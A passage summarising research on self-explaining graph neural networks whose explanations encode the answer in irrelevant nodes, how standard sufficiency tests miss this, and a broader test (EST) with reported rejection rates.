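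The selected piece can also be unrelated to the reason for the prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to output "yes" for violet and "no" for green. The network is always right, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such solutions can be optimal for five existing designs.

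The green node is not a sufficient explanation for the whole network, because the extractor still responds to the other nodes. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, so the network answers "no" and gives the green node as its explanation. Removing three red nodes leaves the green node in place but changes the answer to "yes". Some standard tests can't detect this counterexample. If a test removes everything except the green node, the red and blue counts are tied at zero and the answer is still "no". If a test removes only edges, the counts don't change.

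To measure how often tests miss such explanations, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to produce them. On the red-and-blue task, a test that removes edges rejected between 0% and 11% of the explanations, depending on the network, and a test that removes everything outside the explanation rejected between 12% and 32%. The edge-removal test did much better on graphs made from MNIST images, where it rejected 99%.

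Azzolin and colleagues propose a broader test, EST, which keeps the explanation and tries different selections of the remaining nodes and edges. On the red-and-blue task, it rejected 48% to 49% of the explanations with 50 tries per graph, and about 65% with more tries. EST is an attack, so passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is sufficient. Passing with every possible selection would prove it for that graph, but the number of selections doubles with each additional node or edge that can be left out.

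Ordinary training can produce these explanations too. One network classified 86.8% of the MNIST graphs correctly while its explanations highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of those explanations. Pressure to keep explanations short may contribute. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes designs that penalise the size of the selected piece, and a single irrelevant node that encodes the answer is as small as an explanation can get.

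The opposite result also occurred on a sentence sentiment classification task, where one network had an accuracy of 84% and neither EST nor the two narrower tests rejected any of its explanations. The network had selected the entire graph as its explanation every time, so there was nothing outside the explanation for the tests to change.
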